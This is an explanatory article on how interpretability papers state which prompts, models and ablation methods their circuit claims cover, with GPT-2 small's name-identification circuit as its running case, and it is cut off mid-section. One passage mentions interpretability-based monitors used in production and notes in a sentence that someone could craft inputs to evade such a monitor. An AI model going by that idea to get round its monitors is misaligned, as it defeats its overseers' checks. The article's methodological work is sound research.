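# How to state which inputs an interpretability claim covers

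## What an interpretability claim says, and about which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, rather than only by comparing inputs with outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical finding assigns a function to some parts of a model, for example that certain components complete a certain kind of sentence, or that a pattern of internal numbers represents refusal. Researchers get such a finding by running a particular model on a particular collection of texts, and they might have found something else with other texts. A summary short enough for an abstract has little room for these conditions.

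### One sentence inside a model

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, that pick the recipient's name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example has about fourteen, counting the comma. At each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in every layer. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to a later one, giving each earlier token a weight. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. At the final "to", three heads late in the model put 59% of their weight, on average, on the recipient's name and copy it towards the output. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the activations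 at each token separately. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

A circuit is a subset of these components, along with the connections among them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and three heads near the output copy the remaining name.

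To find out whether a head matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation replaces the head's activation with another value to remove the information it carries. The replacement might be the head's average activation over many similar sentences, which removes anything specific to Mary. Activation patching usually takes the replacement from a run on another input. For instance, one could run the model on the example sentence, give a single head the activation it had when the sentence contained three unrelated names, and measure how far the preference for "Mary" drops. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a component's importance as this drop, the score on the ordinary run minus the score on the patched run. The terms "ablation" and "activation patching" overlap in practice because some researchers patch in zeros or averages.

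Some claims describe what the activations represent without naming a circuit. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. For example, the activations might grow along one direction whenever a name has occurred before. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether the second "John" is a repeat. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

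### A circuit claim in full

A fully stated circuit claim has this form: circuit C scores about as well as model M on metric m, with prompts drawn from D and replacement activations drawn from R.

D is the prompt distribution, the procedure that generates or samples the prompts, including its probabilities. R is the reference distribution, which supplies the inputs for the replacement activations. The metric m turns the output into a number. In Wang and colleagues' paper, M is GPT-2 small, C is the 26 heads, and D produces sentences like the Mary-and-John example. R uses the same sentence frames with three random names, so no name is the right answer. Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

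Faithfulness measures the "about as well" in this claim:

faithfulness = E[m(C)] / E[m(M)]

E is the average over prompts drawn from D. The formula doesn't show the reference distribution, but the numerator depends on it, because the circuit can't produce an output until values from that distribution replace the missing components. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 over the prompts. The circuit's average is 0.46 lower, at 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's.

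The missing components here are only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the 87% was measured with 26 heads and all the MLPs, which is much more of the model than the head count suggests.

Authors also use the word "faithfulness" for different quantities, so a faithfulness of 0.1 can mean nearly opposite things in two papers. Wang and colleagues use it for the difference, 0.46, where a lower number is better. Barez and colleagues call the ratio "sufficiency" and use "attribution faithfulness" for the agreement between a method's importance scores and the effects of interventions.

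Even a ratio close to 1 doesn't show that the circuit is the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that leaves out, among others, eight backup heads, which take over the copying when the main heads are removed. The cruder circuit's score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the careful circuit's did. The researchers found the cruder circuit's gaps only when they knocked out further heads in both the circuit and the model and compared the two again. The careful circuit did better under random knockouts, but it also failed when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads. Its score then differed from that of the model with the same heads knocked out by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Faithfulness is therefore stronger evidence that C can do the task on D than that M uses only C to do it.

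### The same words, a different claim

An abstract might contain the sentence "a circuit of 26 attention heads identifies the indirect object". If D, R, M or m changes, the same sentence can express a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

Wang and colleagues changed the prompts by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names occurred twice. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, errors did not increase (0.4%), so adding text was not in itself the cause. These figures are for the full model. The researchers left the circuit's performance on such prompts to future work, but noted that the heads that normally suppress "John" also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern outside their analysis. Because faithfulness is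 measured relative to the full model's logit difference, a circuit that again fell short by 0.46 would have a faithfulness of about 63% instead of 87%.

The heads may differ in another model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the output, but some of them attended to neither name. Saying "GPT-2 does it this way" would therefore generalize from one model to a whole family.

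The reference distribution is easy to overlook because it never appears in the prompt. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the faithfulness score changes with the ablation method and even the number of reference sentences.

GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Both metrics describe how well it "identifies the indirect object", but ablation can change one without changing the other. Suppose that removing some heads lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each and leaves all other logits unchanged. The logit difference between the names stays the same, so a circuit without those heads would look perfectly faithful by that measure. But on a prompt with the average values just given, the probability of "Mary" would drop from 49% to about 12%.

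The metric's definition also includes the order in which it averages and divides. If the full model scores 6 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 6 and 0, averaging first and then dividing, as in the formula above, gives 86%, while dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 50%. Averaging first gives more weight to the prompts on which the model is most confident, so a complete failure on a low-scoring prompt has little effect on the result.

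### Tested, claimed and relied on

A circuit claim involves D at least once, because the experiment's prompts come from it. But using the claim involves three sets of inputs. The tested inputs are the ones researchers used to gather the evidence. The input domain is the set of inputs for which they say the claim holds. The relied-on inputs are the ones for which someone later acts as though the claim were true.

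Whenever authors name a behaviour, they make the input domain wider than the set of inputs they tested. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually define a capability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. They then name the capability with an ordinary phrase that has a much wider meaning. Indirect objects, for example, also appear in "gave Mary a drink", in questions, and as pronouns instead of names, but a dataset of sentences that all end in "to" contains none of these.

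On the untested part of the domain, other components may produce the behavior, or the same components may play a different role. The study of the Mary-and-John sentences has an example of the same components playing a different role. Earlier research had described induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they predict "B" after a new "A". Two heads in the circuit do this on repeated random tokens, but in the Mary-and-John sentences their output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John". A description of these heads based only on random tokens would have been correct for those inputs but misleading for the sentences. Wang and colleagues also suspect that narrow test sets make components look redundant when they are not. They think training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but two heads may look like duplicates on a small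 slice of the training data.

A paper can hide this gap even if every statement in it is true. Barez and colleagues complain that existing work often reports results on hand-picked examples or narrow samples, and may not report failures or give a figure for how much the finding covers. Researchers can also close the gap by claiming less. Some now look for the circuit behind a single prompt, so the domain D contains only the input they tested. Such a circuit alone does not support claims about any other prompt.

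The gap between the input domain and the relied-on inputs is different, because it can exist even when a paper contains no error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts the ability to predict a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs as part of understanding it. No experiment tests every possible input, so anyone who wants that kind of understanding will rely on claims beyond their evidence. Companies have begun to do so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools which translate a model's internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The relied-on inputs of such a monitor are all the inputs it receives in production.

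The claim does not cover inputs outside the domain, but a user of the tool may see no sign that an input is outside it, because a probe, for example, returns a number for any activations it receives.

Trouble is possible inside the domain as well, since faithfulness is an average and the mix of inputs can shift. Suppose that a circuit reproduces 95% of the model's score on common prompts and 15% on a rare type, that the model scores equally well on both, and that the rare type makes up a tenth of D. The reported faithfulness is 87%. If half of the prompts in later use are of the rare type, the figure for those prompts is 55%, although each of them belongs to the stated domain and nobody has misreported anything. The mix may also shift on purpose. Wang and colleagues devised their "Mary had a good day" prompts by reasoning from the circuit to inputs that should confuse it, and somebody who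 wanted to evade a monitor could try the same. (They add that, with enough effort, one could have found those prompts without the circuit.)

Authors can narrow the gap between the inputs they tested and the claim's domain by testing more inputs or making a narrower claim. Readers have to judge how much the domain differs from the inputs the claim is later applied to, and they can do that only if the authors state the domain.

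### What a statement has to fix

A scope statement specifies which inputs, models and conditions a paper's claim covers and which ones the authors did not test. Papers normally report the metric with the score, since a score is meaningless without one. They must also specify five other things for a reader to know what the claim is.

1. The prompts: where they come from, how many the authors ran, and how likely the procedure is to produce each kind.
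2. The templates, if there are any. A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots for names, places or other words, and ten thousand prompts from one frame differ only in what fills the slots.
3. The model variant, meaning the exact weights (size, training checkpoint, base or chat-tuned) and any processing that the authors applied to them.
4. The context length, or number of tokens in the tested inputs. Fourteen-token sentences are poor evidence about the same sentence at the end of a long document.
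5. The reference distribution, along with the way in which the authors took replacement activations from it.

The prompts, templates and context length together define D, and the remaining two entries give M and R. Most of this fits on one line if the claim is about a single prompt. A claim about a behaviour with an everyday name takes longer to state, because the name already suggests a domain and the statement has to specify how much of it the claim covers.

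## Describing the prompts

Wang and colleagues described the prompts in their study of the Mary-and-John sentences well enough that several other researchers have rebuilt them. The follow-up work makes it fairly easy to see what the description left out.

"Interpretability in the Wild" calls its task indirect object identification (IOI) and its prompt distribution p_IOI. Each prompt is one of 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 samples, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time.

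With that many samples, the 99.3% has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. But this precision holds only for p_IOI. The 100,000 prompts contain 15 wordings, and the model might behave differently on another. The experiments that trace how one head influences another average over "more than 200" pairs of prompts, so 100,000 is the sample size for the 99.3%, not for the circuit.

### What the fifteen templates share

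Appendix E of the paper lists the templates. A typical one produces "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Others begin with "While", "After" or "Friends", or have the two people working or commuting. In all of them "and" joins the names, one of the two people returns as the subject of the next clause, and the prompt ends in "to". In 13 templates that person gives something or intends to. In the other two, the pair has had a long argument and one of them says something to the other. (The main text describes every example as giving, so the appendix is the better guide.)

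Experiments on these prompts cannot reveal that the model depends on something all the templates share. The model turned out to depend on one such shared element, the word "and". The circuit relies on a signal for the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues expected this signal to encode mainly the distance between the two "Johns", but they left the question open.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues returned to it in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using small networks trained to represent activations with a few features out of many. The features suggested that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". To check this, they replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. One set of replacement prompts had new names and extra filler text, but kept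 the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these, the model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. The other set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

In p_IOI, the name after "and" is always the second name in the sentence, so no number of samples could separate "comes after 'and'" from "comes second". The researchers separated them by using "alongside", a word from outside the templates. Their experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 small fails on "Mary alongside John", because they put activations from such sentences into sentences with "and". A reader can't tell from Appendix E whether other heads would make up for the loss on a sentence that has "alongside" throughout.

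Several rules also give the right answer on these prompts. The right name is always the one that occurs once and always the one that was not mentioned last, so a model could follow either rule and score 100%.

### Word lists, tokens and seeds

According to Appendix E, the names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. The appendix doesn't print the lists, which would have taken only a few lines, so it's unclear whether there are 20 places and 20 objects or 20 words in total. The templates would produce about 51 million sentences in a single name order with 20 of each, or about 13 million with ten of each. Neither figure matches the 9 million sentences in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, for which ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on every possible sentence in one name order.

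That exhaustive run also showed that the model fails for some names, including Lisa. Average accuracy can easily hide such failures. With 100 names, each is the right answer in 1% of prompts, so a model that is right 99.3% of the time could still fail on 70% of the prompts whose answer is "Lisa".

All the words in p_IOI are one token long. Wang and colleagues needed this because they average activations position by position over sentences from the same template, and a two-token name would shift the position of every later token. The reason is sound, but the restriction belongs in the stated input domain because it excludes many real names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* suggests that GPT-2 may do worse with uncommon, non-Western or multi-token names than with "Lisa". Which names are one token long also depends on the tokenizer, so a list that works for GPT-2 may not work for another model.

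Larger word lists can be split between training and testing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and assigns half of each to training and half to testing. One template appears only in the test set. The test therefore checks whether what was fit in training also works with new words and a new template. These prompts are still less varied than arbitrary English, but success on them is better evidence of generalization than success on a second sample from the same lists.

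Recent papers often record how to regenerate the prompts. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), for example, samples templates and words with a recorded seed and constructor (the code that builds the prompts). The seed fixes the random choices, so anyone with the same code gets the same sentences. But a reader without the code can't use the seed, and a reader with the code still has to run it to see the sentences, so the seed supplements the templates and word lists but can't replace them.

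### Two name orders

Researchers label the order of the names with letters, A for the recipient and B for the giver. "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA. If John comes first in the opening clause, the sentence is BABA. If a generator produced only ABBA prompts, a model could succeed by always choosing the first name. That rule would be right half the time on an even mix of ABBA and BABA prompts.

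Wang and colleagues use both orders and average their main results over the mixture, but Appendix E doesn't give the proportions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states in two words that its mix is uniform.

The balance matters partly because the model treats the two orders differently. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, compared one sentence in both orders. The important attention heads were the same, but the features in the two circuits were completely different. When "Mary" came after "and", the model relied on a feature for an entity in that position. When the name came before "and", the model used a feature for something like the main topic of the text. They warn that their analysis is specific to certain inputs, which in this case were a single pair of sentences.

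Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) asked the question on a much larger scale in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They sampled 100 prompts for each of the 15 p_IOI templates in each of the two name orders, 3,000 in all. This is better than drawing templates at random because every wording gets the same weight and has enough prompts for its own result.

The ACC++ method traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for the signals that made the head attend to a particular token. A signal is a small part of an earlier component's output. The method removes the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, then moves back to the components that sent those signals. This takes one run of the model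 and no comparison inputs.

The result for each prompt is a set of connections, along with the direction in the activations that each connection uses. The researchers measured how far apart two circuits are with the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (items in both circuits) / (items in at least one)

They then grouped the circuits by distance, without using the template labels. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups, ABBA and BABA, with no clear division by wording inside them. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. The circuits of Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, did not divide cleanly by name order or wording.

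How different the circuits look depends on what one compares. The groups became clearer when the researchers compared connections instead of lists of components, and clearer still when they added the directions. So a list of GPT-2 small's heads may well hold for both orders, but anyone describing what those heads respond to has to name the order.

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), for example, is one of the three heads that copy the name to the output, and it does so in both orders. Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit from each group and compared the signals that reach this head at the final "to". The signals had negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head finds Kelly through a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". In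 the ABBA example, the answer is the first item, and the labels describe vaguer structural cues. A language model wrote these labels, and the researchers call them suggestive, but they fit what Kissane and colleagues found about "and" using a different method.

No one could have predicted that name order would matter for one model and wording for another. A paper that reports its score separately for each template and order lets readers find such a difference, though this requires a table with 30 entries.

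Franco and colleagues also translated the task. They built 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese from four templates, using both name orders, and ran them through mGPT, a multilingual model. mGPT mostly used the same components in all four languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits rose with the languages' syntactic distance (correlation 0.83) and their distance in ancestry (0.88), and the figures for Gemma-2 2B were similar.

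Those correlations are based on six language pairs, which come from only four languages and so aren't independent. The researchers call the result suggestive. The sentences also differ in grammar. All the Spanish templates have "le" before the verb, which indicates that there is a recipient before the sentence mentions one, and the English templates have nothing like it.

### Why one model scores 99.3% and 79.7%

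*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) reports that GPT-2 small reaches 79.7% accuracy on indirect object identification, and describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. But neither of Wang and colleagues' metrics is accuracy, and their closest figure is 99.3%. The two studies used different prompts and different scoring, and each difference accounts for part of the gap.

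The 99.3% comes from comparing two names. A prompt counts as a success if the model ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it gives "the" a higher probability than either. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead take the first word of the model's most probable continuation and count anything except the right name as a failure.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports both kinds of score for the same prompts. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in about 99% of them. By the stricter score, which requires the right name to be the top token, it succeeds in only about 91%.

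Most of the remaining gap comes from one object, "the keys". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Without those 45 prompts, its accuracy is 92.5%, close to the 91% in the other study.

The templates in Appendix E put "a" before the object, so "the keys" doesn't fit them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they took their eight objects from the original lists, but p_IOI as published could hardly produce "John gave the keys to". Although both papers use the same name for the task, the prompts that do the most damage in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's paper lie outside p_IOI.

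Accuracy also varied somewhat with the seed, from 79.7% to 85.7% over five seeds, with a mean of 83.3%. The headline figure of 79.7% is the lowest of the five. That run happened to draw 45 prompts with keys, whereas an even share would be 37 or 38. With an even share and the same failure rates, its accuracy would have been about 82%.

The drop of about seven points from scoring and the further drop of thirteen from the keys may not be separable. "John gave the keys to" has a very natural continuation that isn't a person, as in "the keys to the car". If the model was writing "the", it failed the strict test without preferring "John" to "Mary", and might pass the other test on the same prompts. This is a guess, because the published results don't distinguish between wrong words and nobody seems to have reported both scores for these 300 prompts. The model's released predictions should make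 the guess easy to check.

Using different prompts can also change the score, even when the scoring method stays the same. *From Correlation to Cause* uses one sentence frame with 16 names, seven places and seven objects, and finds that the model prefers the right name every time. The forum post *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* uses eight frames in which the two people go to a named place, such as Cedar Park. The model prefers the right name in 95.4% of the post's 128 control prompts.

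| Study | Prompts | What counts as success | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Correlation to Cause* | One frame, 16 names | Right name above wrong name | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 frames, 100 names | Right name above wrong name | 99.3% |
| *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* | Held-out frame and words | Right name above wrong name | about 99% |
| *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't* | Eight frames, 16 name pairs | Right name above wrong name | 95.4% |
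| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Four frames, without "the keys" | First word is the right name | 92.5% |
| *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* | Held-out frame and words | Right name is the top token | about 91% |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Four frames, all eight objects | First word is the right name | 79.7% |

Scoring also changes the distribution D when researchers drop the prompts that the model gets wrong. Franco and colleagues, for instance, traced circuits only for prompts on which the model predicted the right name. That is reasonable if the question is how the model succeeds, but D then contains only successes. Requiring the right name to be the top token would remove about 9% of the test prompts in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and requiring it only to beat the other name would remove about 1%.

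Filtering may also remove prompts very unevenly. In the 300-prompt study, the strict test would remove nearly all the sentences about keys. The word list for a circuit found on the remaining prompts would still include "the keys", even though there would be almost no evidence about them. A paper that filters its prompts should therefore report the test it used and how many prompts it dropped for each template, and for each word if the lists are short.

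### Claims about templates and claims about ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tests head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary text instead of templates. Wang and colleagues had already found that this head lowers the score of the right name on their templates, and they speculated that it hedges against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love". In the Mary-and-John sentences, the word about to be repeated is the right answer, so the head appears to work against the task.

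They claim that this is the head's main role across GPT-2 small's whole training distribution. The text they tested comes from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the training data, so the tested inputs are a stand-in for the input domain, and the paper identifies them as such. It also gives a figure for how much the explanation covers. The researchers deleted everything the head does except the mechanism they describe, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They compared this with the movement when they ablated the head's direct effect on the output:

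effect explained = 1 − (average change with only the mechanism kept) / (average change with the head ablated)

The result is 76.9%. They add that they can't explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly.

This domain is much wider than 15 templates, but it is also vaguer, because belonging to "the training distribution" is a matter of degree, while anyone can check whether a sentence fits a template. The average also gives most weight to whatever is common in web text. Sentences like the Mary-and-John example are probably so rare there that the explanation could fail on all of them without visibly changing the 76.9%. A claim about one kind of sentence therefore still needs a test on that kind of sentence.

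Sampling from a corpus needs to be described in as much detail as sampling from a generator. McDougall and colleagues also sampled completions from the 5% where the head had the greatest effect, and they report that 80% of the sampled completions were cases of copy suppression, whereas the 76.9% is an average over OpenWebText as a whole.

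## Describing the comparison inputs used to switch components off

When researchers ablate part of a model, they usually get the replacement activations by running the model on a second set of inputs. Papers tend to describe this second set more briefly than the test prompts, even though it determines what the ablation removes.

### Four ways to replace an activation

At the final "to" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads that copy the name carry at least two pieces of information: a name comes next, and the name is Mary. The first is the same for every prompt of this kind and the second isn't. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates such parts by splitting an activation into its average over a reference distribution, μ, and the current prompt's deviation from that average:

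activation on prompt x = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes both parts. It needs no reference inputs, but 0 is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so zeroing the head can disturb those components even if they never used the name. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation anyway, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when nothing replaces it.

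Mean ablation replaces the activation with μ. This removes what varies across the reference distribution and keeps what is constant in it. The heads would still signal that a name comes next, but not which one. (Strictly, only the constant part of the activation survives. If a head signalled "a name comes next" with different numbers for each name, averaging would blur that too.)

Resample ablation copies the activation from a run on one other input, x′, which gives μ + δ(x′). This also preserves whatever the two inputs have in common, but the head now signals a wrong name instead of no particular name. The difference can be large. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, tests a model on naming which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With resample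 ablation, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend taking activations from other prompts, partly because this tends to keep the model closer to its normal states, though it doesn't guarantee normal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that activations often leave the model's natural distribution under a wide range of interventions. One reason is that a value can be normal by itself but not in combination with the values around it. Such a departure may be harmless, or it may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

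Noise ablation adds random numbers to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words when they enter the model, and then runs the model on the result to get the replacement activations. This method uses no second sentence, but the size of the noise matters just as much as the choice of a second sentence would. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the study that introduced the method.

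Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to word embeddings, at three times the embeddings' standard deviation, with swapping in a similar word. When they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, the strongest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. In the Mary-and-John sentences, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, though Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the second "John" as a repeat. The head mostly stopped detecting the repeat when the second "John" was noisy, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism the experiment was supposed to measure. The evidence is tentative, and the word swap gave the sharper result for some arithmetic tasks.

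### Three names instead of two

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over reference sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They call this distribution p_ABC. Averaging over the Mary-and-John sentences themselves would have been simpler, and it would also have removed the names, since they vary there too.

But every one of those sentences repeats a name, so their average would have kept the repetition. A head that detects the second "John" as a repeat would then look unimportant, because its replacement would carry the same signal. In p_ABC no name occurs twice, so the average doesn't carry that signal, and ablating the head removes the information that the model needs for the task.

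The averages are separate for each position and template because the word at a given position can be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. An average over all templates would also have removed this grammatical information.

The 87% faithfulness therefore describes a circuit that gets some help from the ablated heads. The test prompts and the reference sentences share the same sentence frame, so these heads still supply information about the frame and the fact that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues say the choice of ablation depends on what the circuit should include. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation, and one who takes it as given that the model will output a name should use mean ablation.

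### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues define an ablation by six choices:

1. Granularity: whether the parts are layers, heads, neurons or features.
2. Component type: whether the ablation replaces a part's whole output, a single connection between two parts (an edge), or a whole path from input to output.
3. Value: zero, mean, resample or noise.
4. Token positions: all of them, or only those at which the circuit isn't supposed to use the part.
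5. Direction: whether the researchers damage a normal run or repair a damaged one.
6. Set: whether they ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example why the fifth choice matters. Suppose that a component C works only if both A and B do. Damaging A in a normal run stops C, so A looks essential. But if both A and B are damaged, repairing A alone doesn't restore C, so A looks irrelevant.

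Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found no two with the same combination. Six of the seven used resample ablation, so "we used resample ablation" would not have distinguished those six.

They then varied the test that had given 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit. The original test replaced whole heads outside the circuit with means and distinguished between token positions.

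| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant only for whole heads) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Divide prompt by prompt, then average | Higher |
| Test only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |

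Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The circuit was originally a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating connections with those positions specified is the closest test of the original hypothesis. That test gave a median score well above 100%. The preference for "Mary" was stronger in the isolated circuit than in the full model, which suggests that something outside the circuit normally weakens that preference.

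The effect of the number of reference sentences is probably the easiest to miss. The original averages came from about seven sentences per template, so each name in those sentences still contributed about a seventh of the average. With more sentences, these contributions cancel out. Resample ablation amounts to averaging over one sentence, which may be why it also gave lower scores.

Scores for individual prompts varied widely even with a fixed method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can get that large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and they encourage researchers to report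 the worst case too.

The evidence suggests that no one type of ablation is always the strictest. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions, and it did much better when they ablated connections with means than with resampling. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the opposite result for circuits found with resampling on a similar task. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B was 0.00, though a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92.

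Ablating connections doesn't always raise the score either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits that copy a repeated sequence. Depending on the model, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the connections that the circuits shared, and 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept everything that the same components send out.

### When the correct circuit is undefined

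Miller and colleagues tested whether there is a correct circuit that different ablations are just better or worse ways to find. They used a model whose algorithm is known, built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The model needs no training, and anyone can read the program. One such program outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters up to that point that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

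The compiled model has a connection from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses only one thing from this connection, the position of each character. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- With resample ablation, the replacement comes from another string. The third character of that string is also in third position, so the replacement carries the same position information and the output doesn't change. The circuit doesn't need the connection.
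- With zero ablation, the position information disappears and the model fails. The circuit needs the connection.

Both answers are valid, because the first circuit computes the proportion in a model that already has the positions, while the second also has to supply the positions.

An earlier study graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods seemed to make errors. But all three searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues changed two of the methods to ablate connections, then graded all three against the resample-ablation circuit, which they recovered perfectly. The original grades therefore partly reflected the difference between the two definitions of the circuit.

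### Fixed pairs in a benchmark

One response is to have everyone use the same comparison inputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, pairs every test prompt with a set of counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the prompt. Researchers take the replacement activations from these inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues fixed the pairs because they think the counterfactual largely defines the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a community competition, describes the same fixed pairs.

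MIB has eight counterfactuals for each Mary-and-John prompt. The table lists the three-name version from the original study first, then four of MIB's eight. The names in the test prompt are Mary, John, John, and the rest of the sentence is the same in every version.

| Names in the reference prompt | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Paul, Lucy | All names, and the repetition | Only the sentence frame |
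| Anna, Paul, Paul | All names | The repetition, and the position of the right answer |
| Mary, John, Lucy | The repetition | The first two names and their positions |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is right | Both names, and the fact that one is repeated |
| John, Mary, John | The order of the first two names | Which name is right |

Mueller and colleagues compare circuits using the version with Mary, John and Lucy, which they call "ABC". Wang and colleagues' p_ABC has nearly the same name but uses different reference inputs. In a model like GPT-2, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If only the third name changes, every activation before it is identical in the two runs, so ablating a head at those earlier positions has no effect. The original circuit contains heads that act on the word right after the first "John", and leaving them out at that position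 does not affect the result of MIB's test.

MIB also measures faithfulness differently, by subtracting the score of a model with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

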